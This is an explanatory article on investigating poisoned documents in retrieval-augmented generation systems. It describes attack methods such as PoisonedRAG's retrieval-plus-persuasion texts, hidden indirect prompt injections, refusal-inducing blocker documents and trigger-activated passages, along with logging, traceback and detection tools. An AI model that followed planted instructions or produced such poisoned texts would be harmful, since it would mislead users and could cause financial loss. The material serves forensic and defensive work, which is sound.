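# Tracing poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation incidents

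## How a planted document reaches an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application answers a question by looking up stored text and giving it to a language model along with the user's query. Organisations use RAG for staff assistants, customer support, legal and medical reference and web search, largely because they can update the stored text without retraining the model. The documents that the application searches are its knowledge base, and often a good part of them come from outside, such as web pages, product reviews, support tickets and files that staff upload. A poisoned document is one that somebody has planted in the knowledge base, or altered, to make the application give an answer or take an action of their choosing.

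People who investigate such incidents start with a misgeneration, which is an output that someone has flagged as wrong or harmful, whatever its cause. If a document was responsible, it may have been in the knowledge base for weeks. Researchers call the search for the responsible stored text traceback, and it works backward from the answer to the document.

### Ingestion: from page to stored vector

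*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoning under realistic conditions, divides the path from planted document to answer into two phases. The ingestion phase runs when a new document arrives and includes fetching, parsing, splitting, embedding and storing it. The serving phase runs when a user asks something.

Suppose a company's staff assistant draws on the internal wiki, and someone adds a page giving a false bank account for a supplier, Harlow Freight. A connector fetches the page on its next run. A parser strips the layout and keeps the text, sometimes including text hidden from human readers. The next step splits the text into chunks, which the application stores and retrieves as single units. Hu and colleagues chose chunks of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) after tuning for accuracy. If a cut falls inside the planted passage, it leaves two fragments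 that may each be too weak to work alone. Many earlier attacks looked more effective than they were because researchers had tested them on very short documents that needed no splitting.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together. A database called a vector store holds the embeddings, usually with each chunk's text and metadata such as a source address, and finds those nearest to a query. From this point on, the application works only with chunks. Whether anyone can later trace a chunk back to the wiki page, its author and its date depends on what the ingestion step kept. This record of a chunk's origin and history is called its provenance.

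### Serving: from query to answer

Three weeks later an employee asks which account the company uses to pay Harlow Freight. The application embeds the question, and the vector store compares the result with the stored embeddings. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}=\frac{q_1c_1+q_2c_2}{\sqrt{q_1^2+q_2^2}\;\sqrt{c_1^2+c_2^2}}$$

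The right-hand form is for two dimensions, but real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Let the query be (4, 3), the planted chunk (3, 4), a genuine chunk about Harlow's invoices (5, 0) and a chunk on holiday leave (−3, 4). All four vectors have length 5, so each denominator is 25. The planted chunk scores 24/25 = 0.96, the invoice chunk 20/25 = 0.80 and the holiday chunk 0.

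The application takes the K chunks most similar to the query, called the top-K. With K = 2, it takes the planted chunk and the invoice chunk. Some systems rank by the plain dot product, without dividing by the vectors' lengths, so longer vectors can score higher. Stretching the invoice vector to (10, 0) leaves its cosine at 0.80 but doubles its dot product to 40, above the planted chunk's 24. Anyone reconstructing a ranking therefore needs to know which measure the system used.

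Software then pastes the retrieved chunks into a prompt template with the operator's instructions and the user's question, and the model generates an answer from the assembled prompt. If the operator logs these steps, the log forms an execution trace containing the query, retrieved chunks, assembled prompt, model version, output and any tool calls for one request. The trace is longer when the model acts as an agent and searches repeatedly. *SoK* (2026), a review of such agentic systems, points out that each further search is another chance to pick up planted text.

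### Two conditions for a successful poisoning

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an attack that later researchers have used as a standard point of comparison, derived two conditions that a poisoned text has to meet. Under the retrieval condition, the text must rank in the top-K for the target query. Under the generation condition, it must move the model towards the attacker's answer once it is in the prompt. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, put both into one expression. The attacker looks for a text *h* that maximises

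$$P_{\mathrm{LLM}}\big(t \mid q,\; R_K(q,\, D\cup\{h\})\big)$$

where *q* is the query, *t* the attacker's answer, *D* the knowledge base and *R_K* the K chunks retrieved. If *h* ranks below the cut-off, the retrieved set is the same as it would have been without *h*, and so is the probability of *t*. Ranking high is no use either if the probability stays low with *h* in the prompt.

The two aims can conflict. A copy of the question is about as similar to the question as text can be, but it contains no claim. PoisonedRAG therefore combines a retrieval part *S* with a persuasion part *I*. The attacker creates *I* first, by asking a language model for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to the false answer. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the answer "Tim Cook", the result was a short news item about a surprise change of leadership. The attacker then gives a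 language model the passage and the question, and asks for a new passage if the model does not return the false answer. This took between one and three attempts on average. An attacker with no access to the retriever uses the target question as *S* and places it before *I*. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can optimise the wording of *S* instead.

With five such texts per question in a knowledge base of about 2.7 million, the attack produced the false answer for 97% of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Zou and colleagues also tested each part of the text separately. The question alone was always retrieved but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The persuasion part alone succeeded 69% of the time because it was not always retrieved. On HotpotQA, another question set, the persuasion part worked just as well without the question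 in front, since it was already similar enough to the question to be retrieved. An investigator who looks only for chunks that open with the exact question would miss texts that contain only the persuasion part.

The 97% should be discounted somewhat, because five planted texts can fill all five places in the prompt. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted only one PoisonedRAG text per question and measured success rates of 40 to 66% on GPT-5.2 and 30 to 46% on GPT-5.5, depending on the question set. Hu and colleagues also found that rephrasing the questions cut the success of earlier attacks by a further 40 to 50%, though an attack they trained to withstand rephrasing and splitting lost only about 7%.

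### What the planted text can do

The payload is the part of the text that does the damage. Attackers have used four kinds, and one document can combine several.

Some planted documents make **a false claim**, as the Harlow Freight page and the Tim Cook item did. More recent versions anticipate that other documents will contradict the claim. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest data, so the text reads much like an honest correction. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a version of it on GPT-5.5 and recorded success rates of 69 to 91%, the highest of the five attacks they compared on that model.

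**A hidden instruction** is planted text that orders the model to do something, such as ignore the other sources or send data somewhere. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use the usual term, indirect prompt injection, for instructions that sit in external content and enter the prompt through the application's own logic. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes how an attacker may submit them in a product review or support ticket, in a form invisible to human reviewers. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) lists carriers that typically survive ingestion, including off-screen HTML, the alternative text of images and zero-width characters. Hiding an instruction does not help the document rank higher in retrieval. According to *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026),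 most earlier tests assumed that the instruction was already in the prompt. In that paper's own setting, one published method, which put a harmless company description in front of a poisoned email, almost never got the email retrieved.

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) shows that a single planted "blocker" document can make the application decline to answer. The stated reason is a lack of information or a safety concern. Someone might use a blocker to hide bad reviews or customer complaints. A refusal attracts little notice because language models often refuse for ordinary reasons, and it contains no claim to check. Most investigations begin with a user report, and this payload is probably the least likely to produce one.

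**Text that acts only on a trigger.** In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) made a passage that the retriever selects only when the query contains a chosen word or name, such as "LeBron James". They searched for wording that made the passage less similar to a set of ordinary queries and more similar to the same queries with the trigger added. Repeating the trigger alone did not work. They kept the passage shorter than the retriever's passage length so that it would not be split. The attack succeeded against NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, a product that answers questions from files on the user's computer. Once retrieved, such a passage can have effects including biased opinions, refusals and disclosure of the other retrieved passages.

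All four can go unused for weeks because a stored chunk has no effect until a query brings it into the top-K. Shafran and colleagues' blockers were retrieved for their target query more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated ones, so spot checks with other questions would have found nothing wrong. A planted document can also start reaching answers without a new kind of query. If someone deletes the genuine page that used to outrank it, a question that was previously safe may now retrieve it.

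### Other explanations for a bad answer

A wrong answer may be the model's own mistake, and most have nothing to do with an attacker. Zou and colleagues' system, running an older model, answered only 70 to 83% of the target questions correctly before they planted any documents. Hu and colleagues measured hallucination (invented content) in 2 to 6% of answers from two small models with clean knowledge bases. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call user reports of such errors "non-poisoned feedback". A traceback tool that treats every report as an attack will search for poisoned documents even when there are none.

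A document can cause a wrong answer without having been poisoned, because policies lapse, prices change, and people write down the wrong account number. Natanzi and Tang list both stale and poisoned documents among the weaknesses of retrieval systems. An honest error and a deliberate falsehood can have the same wording and differ in who wrote them and why.

The user may have caused the output through direct prompt injection, which *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines as an attempt by the user to override the system's instructions with a message. A screenshot that shows only the answer will not reveal whether this happened.

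A new embedding model changes how documents are ranked, and a new language model responds differently to the same chunks. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, a simple instruction-style attack succeeded 36 to 59% of the time on GPT-4o and 91 to 99% on GPT-5.2. An upgrade can therefore cause a planted document to affect answers long after it was added, and the first bad answer may then date from the upgrade. The fault can also lie in the language model, with no poisoned document involved. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) examines backdoors in the model itself. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers with and without defences, on clean and poisoned knowledge bases, and found that defences sometimes introduce answers matching the attacker's target. An answer that fits a suspected attacker's purpose is therefore a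 reason to investigate further, but not proof of poisoning.

### The investigator's five questions

1. **Was it a document?** The rival explanations have to be excluded first, chiefly by replay, which means running the recorded request again, unchanged or with some text removed.
2. **Which one?** Several retrieved chunks may support the same wrong answer, and traceback algorithms can help to rank the suspects.
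3. **When did it enter?** The time between a poisoned document's ingestion and the discovery of its effect is its dwell time, and it bounds the period during which the document could have done harm.
4. **Through whom?** The account that uploaded a file may belong to its author, to a colleague who passed it on in good faith or to an automatic connector.
5. **Whom did it affect?** The person who complained is seldom the only candidate. The same chunk was available to every user whose query ranked it in the top-K, including those who believed the answer and paid the wrong account.

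## What query, retrieval and prompt logs show

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose assistant tells a claims officer that a policy covers some damage. A dispute follows, and the insurer has to reconstruct the request. Its performance monitoring recorded that the answer took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens, but not which policy document the application retrieved, whether the exclusion clause was in the prompt, or whether a claims note in the prompt contained an instruction. An organisation can have a lot of this telemetry and still be unable to answer any of the investigator's five questions.

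### What a sufficient trace contains

The table lists the fields that an execution trace needs if someone is to work from a bad answer back to a document.

| Field | What it establishes | Consequence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original and rewritten query | What the user typed, and what the application searched for after rephrasing it | Nobody can repeat the search, because the vector store compared chunks with the rewritten wording |
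| User and access filter | Who asked, and which chunks that person had permission to see | A chunk may be absent because it ranked low or because the filter removed it, and nobody can name the affected users |
| Embedding model and index version | How the system ranked chunks, and which chunks existed | The same query may give a different ranking today |
| Chunk identifiers, ranks and scores | What the search returned, and by what margin | Investigators have to guess from the present state of the index |
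| Exact chunk text, or its hash | The wording on that day | If someone has edited the page since, the identifier leads to harmless text |
| Assembled prompt | What the model received, in what order, with which operator instructions | Nobody can tell whether a retrieved chunk reached the model, or rule out an injection by the user |
| Model version and settings | Which model answered, and how much randomness the operator allowed | A replay may differ for reasons unrelated to the document |
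| Output | The exact words of the answer | The investigation depends on a screenshot or on memory |
| Tool calls | Further searches, messages, payments and other actions | Harm beyond the answer itself goes unnoticed |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. Changing a single character gives a different code, so a hash can confirm that a surviving copy matches what the model received, but it cannot restore a deleted text.

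Darapaneni and colleagues' trace also records the memory entries that the application read and wrote, and the sources of the model's instructions: the operator, the user, retrieved content, memory or a tool. If the trace lists retrieved content as a source of instructions for an assistant that should only look up facts, a hidden instruction is an obvious possible explanation.

One proposed rule uses two scores to sort wrong answers by cause. Context recall measures whether the retrieved chunks contained what a correct answer needed. Faithfulness measures whether those chunks support the model's answer. Low recall points to a retrieval failure, and adequate recall with low faithfulness points to a model failure. If both scores are adequate, a person reviews the case. The rule gave the right cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes.

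However, "poisoned document" is not one of its outcomes. If the genuine invoice chunk in the Harlow Freight case gives the correct account number, both scores are adequate, because the prompt contains the right number and the planted chunk supports the wrong one. If several planted chunks had pushed the invoice chunk out of the top-K, recall would be low and the case would go to whoever tunes the search engine. The scores help with triage, but an investigator still has to read the chunks.

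### Chunks retrieved, chunks in the prompt and sources cited

An application can retrieve a chunk without passing it to the model. Between the search and the prompt, software may reorder the results, drop duplicates or cut text to fit a length limit. The model can also use a chunk without citing it. In most products the model writes the citations as part of its answer, so they are its own report of what it used, and a planted instruction could make it leave a source out.

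*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a question-answering system that records these things separately. The system retrieved ten documents for each question, limited each to 900 characters in the prompt and let the model cite at most two. A planted sentence that began at the thousandth character would therefore appear in the retrieval record but never reach the model. Because of the citation limit, at least eight of the ten documents could influence an answer without being listed among its sources.

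ProvenAI records every document retrieved, with the identifier used to fetch it, and every document the model cited. On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, the citations scored 72% on average against the dataset's list of supporting documents, but only 54% of the answers were correct. A model can evidently cite the right documents and still answer incorrectly. The comparison used document titles, so it did not test whether the cited passage supported the claim.

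The system can also estimate each document's influence by removing it, generating the answer again and measuring the change:

$$\phi = 0.8\,\Delta a + 0.2\,\Delta c$$

Here Δ*a* is the change in the answer's words and Δ*c* is the change in the set of citations, each ranging from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Faizan and Alharthi give one worked example, a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. By this measure, seven uncited documents were influential and one of the two cited documents was not.

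That result is weaker than it first appears. The ten documents' scores averaged 0.97, so the two below the threshold must still have averaged more than 0.8. Removing almost any document changed nearly all the wording, and the measure counts a reworded answer as changed even if the meaning is the same. The model was also small, with 3 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the influence test for the full run because it needs about eleven generations per question. The example is still a good reason to search beyond the cited sources, but it does not show how often uncited documents determine an answer.

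### Which queries to examine

Investigators start with the reported query, using its exact wording and the account of the person who asked it, because another account may have a different access filter.

Investigators can next check paraphrases of the query, which other users may already have entered in the log or which investigators can write themselves. Rephrasing weakens many attacks, so if a chunk appears for only one wording, someone may have written it for that question. If the chunk appears only when the query contains a particular name, it may be a trigger-based attack like Phantom.

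Investigators should then find every earlier query that retrieved the same chunk, including those that drew no complaint. The chunk must have been in the index by the date of the earliest such query. It may have entered much earlier, so investigators have to get the actual date from ingestion records.

Similar queries that the application answered correctly before the suspected entry date serve as controls. Suppose that someone asked about Harlow Freight's account a month before the complaint, and the log lists the invoice chunk first with a score of 0.80 and another chunk second with 0.55. The planted chunk scores 0.96 against that question and would have come first if it had been available. In general, let *s*(*q*, *c*) be the similarity of the suspect chunk *c* to an old query *q*, and let *s_K* be the lowest score in the logged top-K. If

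$$s(q,c) > s_K$$

and *c* is not in the list, then *c* was probably not in the index at that time. The argument needs logged scores and an unchanged embedding model. It also fails if the access filter hid the chunk, or if the vector store uses a fast approximate search that sometimes misses a near neighbour.

Controls can also suggest a cause other than poisoning. If the retrieved chunks are the same before and after the answers went wrong but the model version is different, the upgrade is a better place to look, though a planted document is still possible.

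### Searching backward and forward

The backward search starts from one answer and produces a list of suspect chunks.

```
backward(answer):
    t = trace of the request that produced answer
    suspects = every chunk in t.prompt           # cited or not
    if t also used memory, a tool result or a stored answer:
        add the chunks behind those, from their own traces
    for c in suspects:
        c.first_seen = time of earliest trace that retrieved c
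        c.fits = does c contain a claim or an instruction
                 that would explain the answer?
    return suspects, those that fit first
```

Chunks that seem unrelated to the output stay on the list, lower down, because a blocker document may have no obvious connection with the refusal it causes. The list shows which chunks the model received, but only a replay with text removed can show which one caused the output.

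The forward search starts from one suspect chunk and looks for everyone it reached.

```
forward(chunk):
    hits = traces where chunk.id or chunk.hash is in t.retrieved
    for t in hits:
        if chunk not in t.prompt:        label t "retrieved only"
        else if t.output repeats the claim
             or follows the instruction: label t "affected"
        else:                            label t "exposed"
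    add every request that reused an answer labelled "affected"
    return users, times, outputs, tool calls and labels
```

The search matches on both identifier and hash because ingesting the same text again may give it a new identifier, while editing a text changes its hash but may not change its identifier. Attackers often plant several texts for one question, as Zou and colleagues did, so investigators should run the search for each suspect text.

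The line about reused answers is easy to overlook. To save money, many applications keep a semantic cache, which stores earlier questions and answers so that an answer can be reused when someone asks nearly the same question. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a cached answer can remain after the document behind it is gone. An employee who receives the wrong Harlow Freight account from the cache will have no retrieval in their trace, and may receive it even after an administrator has removed the planted page. Conversation histories and an assistant's long-term memory can preserve the claim in the same way.

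The labels help decide whom to contact first. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest another aid, a flag that the application sets when someone stores an answer, sends it to another person or relies on it for a decision. An answer that someone relied on to make a payment is more urgent than one that the user read and closed.

### Structured records against text search

Both searches require a log with fields that software can look up, such as "chunks in the prompt". If the log is only a stream of text, an investigator has to search for words instead. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares the two approaches for agents that take many steps.

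The recorder logs eight fields for each action: the action the model proposed, the automated policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the retrieved sources and other context, the versions of the code, and any delegation from another agent. It stores a hash of each retrieved source's content. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between providers and versions.

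The researchers planted failures in three synthetic scenarios. In the one closest to a RAG incident, a malicious instruction in a retrieved document led through several steps to a harmful tool call. They put five queries to the log:

1. Which document was poisoned?
2. Which calls followed?
3. Which policy check, or guardrail, evaluated the destructive action?
4. Had one agent delegated the action to another?
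5. What was the full chain of causes?

For the guardrail query, a text search of plain logs returned 79 records, only one of which was relevant, so its precision (the share of returned records that are relevant) was 0.013. For the delegation query, it returned 13 records, one of them relevant, for a precision of 0.077. It could not reconstruct the chain of causes. Searches of the structured fields had a precision of 1.0 on all five queries and found every relevant record.

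A score of 1.0 was almost guaranteed because the same researchers designed the fields, planted the failures and wrote the queries. They compared the recorder with simple text logs, and a mature audit system would have done better than those logs. No one tested the recorder with independent investigators or on a real incident. The experiment does give an idea of how many false leads an unstructured log can produce, which here was 78 for one useful record. The structured format needed only 204 more bytes per event, 476 instead of 272.

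### What current tools and services record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for a span, the timed record of one operation, in this case a call to a model. The fields have "Development" status, so they may still change. Every span must name the operation and the provider. The conventions also call for the model the application requested and recommend recording the model that answered. These can differ, since an application may request "gpt-4" and get a response from a specific dated version.

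OpenTelemetry makes recording the prompt, output and system instructions opt-in, and warns that they may contain personal data. A team that uses the standard instrumentation with its default settings may therefore have model names and token counts for every request but no text. Tools may also truncate the messages they record. The "top_k" field in the model-call span records a setting for how the model picks its next word, not the number of chunks retrieved.

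According to Greptime (2026), a database company, the OpenTelemetry conventions later added a retrieval span in version 1.40. OpenTelemetry's example list of retrieved documents has an identifier and a score for each document, but no text. That is enough for a forward search, but it doesn't show what a chunk said before someone edited it. Version 1.37 had already changed how the conventions store chat history, and existing tools keep the older format unless someone switches them. OpenTelemetry has since moved the generative AI fields to a separate repository. A search covering many months may have to handle more than one format.

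Cloud providers offer their own records. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of four of them as it stood on 22 May 2026 and rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI systems in use. All four had features for tracing retrieved sources:

- **Amazon Bedrock** returns a source address with each document that its Knowledge Bases retrieve.
- **Anthropic** attaches source attributions to generated text through its Citations feature and search-result blocks.
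- **OpenAI** tags results from its web search and vector stores with source addresses.
- **Google Vertex AI** generates citations through its RAG Engine and its search and maps grounding.

None of the four offered cryptographic proof of where retrieved content came from, and Ansari describes the citations as the model's own attributions, which nobody has independently verified. These features mostly return source information with the answer, so an operator that does not save the response may have nothing to search later. The review also relies on the providers' own descriptions of their products, and Ansari examined Amazon's documentation less closely than the rest.

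Microsoft's Copilot assistants draw on an organisation's own files and emails, and Microsoft documents what their audit log contains. A record lists the user, the time, the model name and version, and each file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed, with its address. A flag on each resource shows whether Microsoft's software detected a "cross prompt injection attack" in it, which is Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. A file without a positive flag may still be poisoned, because a plain false claim contains no instruction to detect.

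The listed fields include message identifiers but not the messages. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says a separate tool ["attempts to retrieve"] the chat text. For detailed interaction data, it refers administrators to eDiscovery, its software for legal searches. According to the same guidance, auditing does not work for Copilot in Teams if transcripts are off. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* notes that some Copilot audit records lacked file data until Microsoft fixed the problem.

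An investigator can use these records to run a forward search by file but not by chunk. If someone has planted one line in a 200-page staff handbook, the search returns every user for whom Copilot opened the handbook, whatever they asked. The investigator needs the message text to narrow the list.

### Retention and dwell time

Logs help only for the period they cover. If a document was in the knowledge base for *D* days before discovery and the operator keeps logs for *L* days, the number of days on which nobody can identify affected users is

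$$\max(0,\; D-L)$$

The controls need logs from before the document entered, so *L* should exceed *D* by at least a few weeks. Log deletion also continues during an investigation, so an operator should suspend it as soon as someone reports a suspicious answer.

The next table applies some documented retention periods to a poisoned document with a dwell time of 200 days. The OpenAI and Google figures come from Ansari, and the 180-day figure comes from Microsoft. The last row, from Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), covers changes that administrators make to agents, so those records would not identify affected users even if they spanned the full 200 days.

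| Log | Retention | Share of 200 days covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI abuse-monitoring logs, by default | 30 days | 15% |
| Google Vertex AI abuse monitoring, designated models | 60 days | 30% |
| Google Vertex AI abuse monitoring, standard | 90 days | 45% |
| Microsoft audit logs for non-Microsoft AI applications | 180 days | 90% |
| Microsoft Purview records of agent administration, with an E5 licence | up to 365 days | 100% |

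Providers keep abuse-monitoring logs for their own purposes, and some customers arrange for no retention. An operator that wants evidence covering a long dwell time needs to keep its own traces.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Article 19(1), which DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act* reproduces, requires providers to keep any of those logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use such systems. These requirements do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cobalt, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed several deadlines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An assistant that answers questions about supplier accounts would probably not count as high-risk, and six months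 is slightly shorter than the 200 days in the example.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

People type health problems, complaints about colleagues and customers' details into assistants, and a complete trace keeps all of it. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a common failure in which a company logs everything for debugging, never deletes it, and discovers during a lawsuit that it must hand over the logs. European and Indian data protection laws require a reason for keeping such data.

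Under their compromise, the operator keeps the structure of each trace (which chunks, which model, which user) but replaces the content with hashes. It keeps the full content only if someone stored, sent or relied on the answer, or if the system blocked the request or sent it for review. It also deletes content sooner than structure.

Logging identifiers and hashes instead of full text only partly supports poisoning investigations. A forward search still works because it needs only identifiers and hashes. Darapaneni and colleagues leave chunk text out of the log because the knowledge base already holds it, but a poisoned document is the one most likely to be missing, because its author removed it or an administrator deleted it in a hurry. Archiving every version of every chunk separately would solve this without storing more user data. Hashed queries are a harder problem. Two paraphrases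 have unrelated hashes, so investigators can't search the log for similar questions, either to find paraphrases or to use as controls.

Encryption keeps more of the evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event under its own key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. This protects users as long as the operator cooperates in choosing what to disclose, but a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it.

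### Missing and altered records

A log can be incomplete even when the traces in it are accurate. Operators often record only a sample of requests to save storage. If the sample is 10% and a planted chunk reached 20 requests, the chance that the log contains none of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If investigators know the sampling rate, they can estimate how many people the chunk reached, but they cannot identify those outside the sample. Darapaneni and colleagues accept sampling for performance data but ask for a complete record of every request whose answer someone might store, send or rely on. Requests that bypass the logging software leave no record even when operators don't sample, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee completeness.

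Someone may also alter the log, for instance an employee who planted a document and has administrator rights. A hash chain makes this harder. Each entry *e_i* includes a hash of the one before it:

$$\mathrm{prev}_i = H(e_{i-1})$$

Changing an entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry stores that entry's hash. Sealing the log in batches of 100, with one hash for each batch, caught those changes as well.

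An intruder who controls the machine can rewrite a log entry and recompute every later hash, leaving a consistent chain with a false history. Detecting this requires a record outside the machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues published the batch hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events, and every rewritten branch in their tests failed to match. They consider this worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, and recommend a hash chain on write-once storage for internal audits. Neither method helps with entries that an intruder writes after taking over the machine, since those can be false from the start.

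## Searching the knowledge base for the documents responsible

When the logs are missing, or list several chunks without showing which one caused the bad answer, an investigator can search the knowledge base. The search starts from the question and the bad answer, which a user's report usually contains. Two tools from largely the same research team, RAGForensics and its successor RAGOrigin, automate this search. Neither needs the internal parameters of the embedding model or the language model, so operators who rent those models can use either tool.

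The idea comes from research on neural networks whose training data someone has poisoned. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) started from a misclassified input and worked back to the training examples responsible, by repeatedly sorting the data into groups and discarding the harmless ones. Many methods of this kind examine the model's parameters. A planted document leaves those unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues restated the problem for RAG when they designed RAGForensics. Given *N* reported queries *q_i* and their wrong outputs *t_i*, the task is to find a set of texts *D_p* whose removal from the knowledge base *D* stops as many of those outputs as possible:

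$$\min_{D_p\subseteq D}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(q_i,\,R_K(q_i,\,D\setminus D_p))\text{ matches }t_i\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The expression has no penalty for removing clean texts, so deleting the entire knowledge base would often solve it. The researchers therefore judge a tool by its false positive rate, the share of clean texts it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate, the share of poisoned texts it misses.

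### RAGForensics: checking texts one at a time

RAGForensics handles each reported question in a loop:

1. Retrieve the top-K texts for the question.
2. Give a language model the question, the reported answer and one of the texts, and ask whether the text pushes towards that answer. Do this for each text.
3. Set aside the texts that the model flags, and retrieve the top-K again from the rest.
4. Stop when the model has passed K different texts as clean.

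In the Harlow Freight case with K = 2, the first search returns the planted chunk and the genuine invoice chunk. The model flags the planted chunk, which contains the account number the employee received, and passes the invoice chunk. The second search returns the invoice chunk and the next most similar text. If the model passes both, the loop ends because it has found two clean texts. If the attacker had planted six versions of the page, the loop would have set them aside two at a time.

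In the prompt, Zhang and colleagues tell the model to use no outside knowledge and to ignore whether the reported answer is correct, because false or harmful text can trigger a model's safety training and disrupt the classification. They also require the model to explain its reasoning briefly before answering yes or no.

With this wording, the model should flag any text that supports the reported answer, including a legitimate page with an outdated account number. An investigator still has to find out whether someone planted the flagged text.

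### How RAGForensics performed

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a set of real queries to the Bing search engine. The three attacks they used were PoisonedRAG with access to the retriever's parameters, PoisonedRAG without that access, and an attack that planted an instruction to give the false answer. For each attack on each question set, they collected 50 wrong answers that matched the attacker's target. They planted five texts per question and set K to 5. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and checked the texts.

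False positive rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.7%, and false negative rates from 0% to 3.2%. Both stayed about the same when the researchers planted up to 40 texts per question. Other checking models did similarly well in most tests, although GPT-4o missed 7.6% of the planted instructions on MS-MARCO.

The researchers then removed the flagged texts and asked the questions again. The system no longer gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions or MS-MARCO, but still gave it for 6 to 12% of the HotpotQA questions. It answered 80 to 84% of the MS-MARCO questions correctly, but only 40 to 56% of the questions from the other two datasets. A wrong answer that differs from the attacker's is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that poisoned texts remain.

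Zhang and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks, which are attacks by someone who knows how the tool works:

- **A misleading label.** The attacker adds a sentence claiming that the text will lead the model to the correct answer. RAGForensics missed at most 2.3% of these texts.
- **A disguise.** The attacker puts the correct answer inside the poisoned text so that it looks harmless. RAGForensics missed at most 4.7%.

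False positive rates stayed below 5% in both cases. The added text sometimes weakened the attack, which succeeded 40% to 98% of the time with no defence.

RAGForensics also checks for wrong answers that poisoning didn't cause. The operator removes the flagged texts and asks the question again, and if the same wrong answer comes back, the tool attributes it to the language model. Zhang and colleagues give no error rate for this check, but their removal results suggest one. On HotpotQA, 6 to 12% of poisoned questions still got the attacker's answer after removal, so the check would have wrongly attributed those answers to the model. The check depends on the search having found the poison. If the search misses every planted text, the wrong answer will tend to come back and be attributed to the model.

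### Why the top-K may not be enough

Even a complete trace may show only some of the texts the attacker planted. The chunks in the logged prompt can explain the answer, but other poisoned texts may have ranked just below the cut-off, perhaps because the attacker's wording was less effective than intended. If an administrator deletes only the logged chunks, these texts move up and the wrong answer can return. RAGForensics deals with this by retrieving again after each removal.

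RAGOrigin, the later tool, first decides how far down the ranking to look. Zhang and colleagues rank the whole knowledge base by similarity to the question and divide the ranking into blocks of K texts. The system's language model answers the question from each block in turn, and another model checks whether the result matches the reported answer. Let *m_j* be 1 if block *j* reproduces the reported answer and 0 if it does not. The search stops after *i* blocks when

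$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} m_j=\frac{i}{2}$$

or in other words, when half the blocks no longer reproduce the answer. All the texts in the tested blocks form the search scope. The next table works through the rule for K = 5, assuming that the poisoned texts rank first and that clean blocks do not reproduce the answer.

| Blocks tested | Texts in scope | Matching blocks with 5 poisoned texts | Matching blocks with 10 poisoned texts |
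|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 of 2, stop | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | 15 | | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 20 | | 2 of 4, stop |

Five poisoned texts therefore give a scope of 10 and ten give a scope of 20, so half the scope is clean in both cases. The rule can still stop the search too early. If poisoned texts fill the top five ranks and a sixth is at rank 14, the search ends at rank 10 and misses the sixth.

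### Scoring the texts and dividing them into groups

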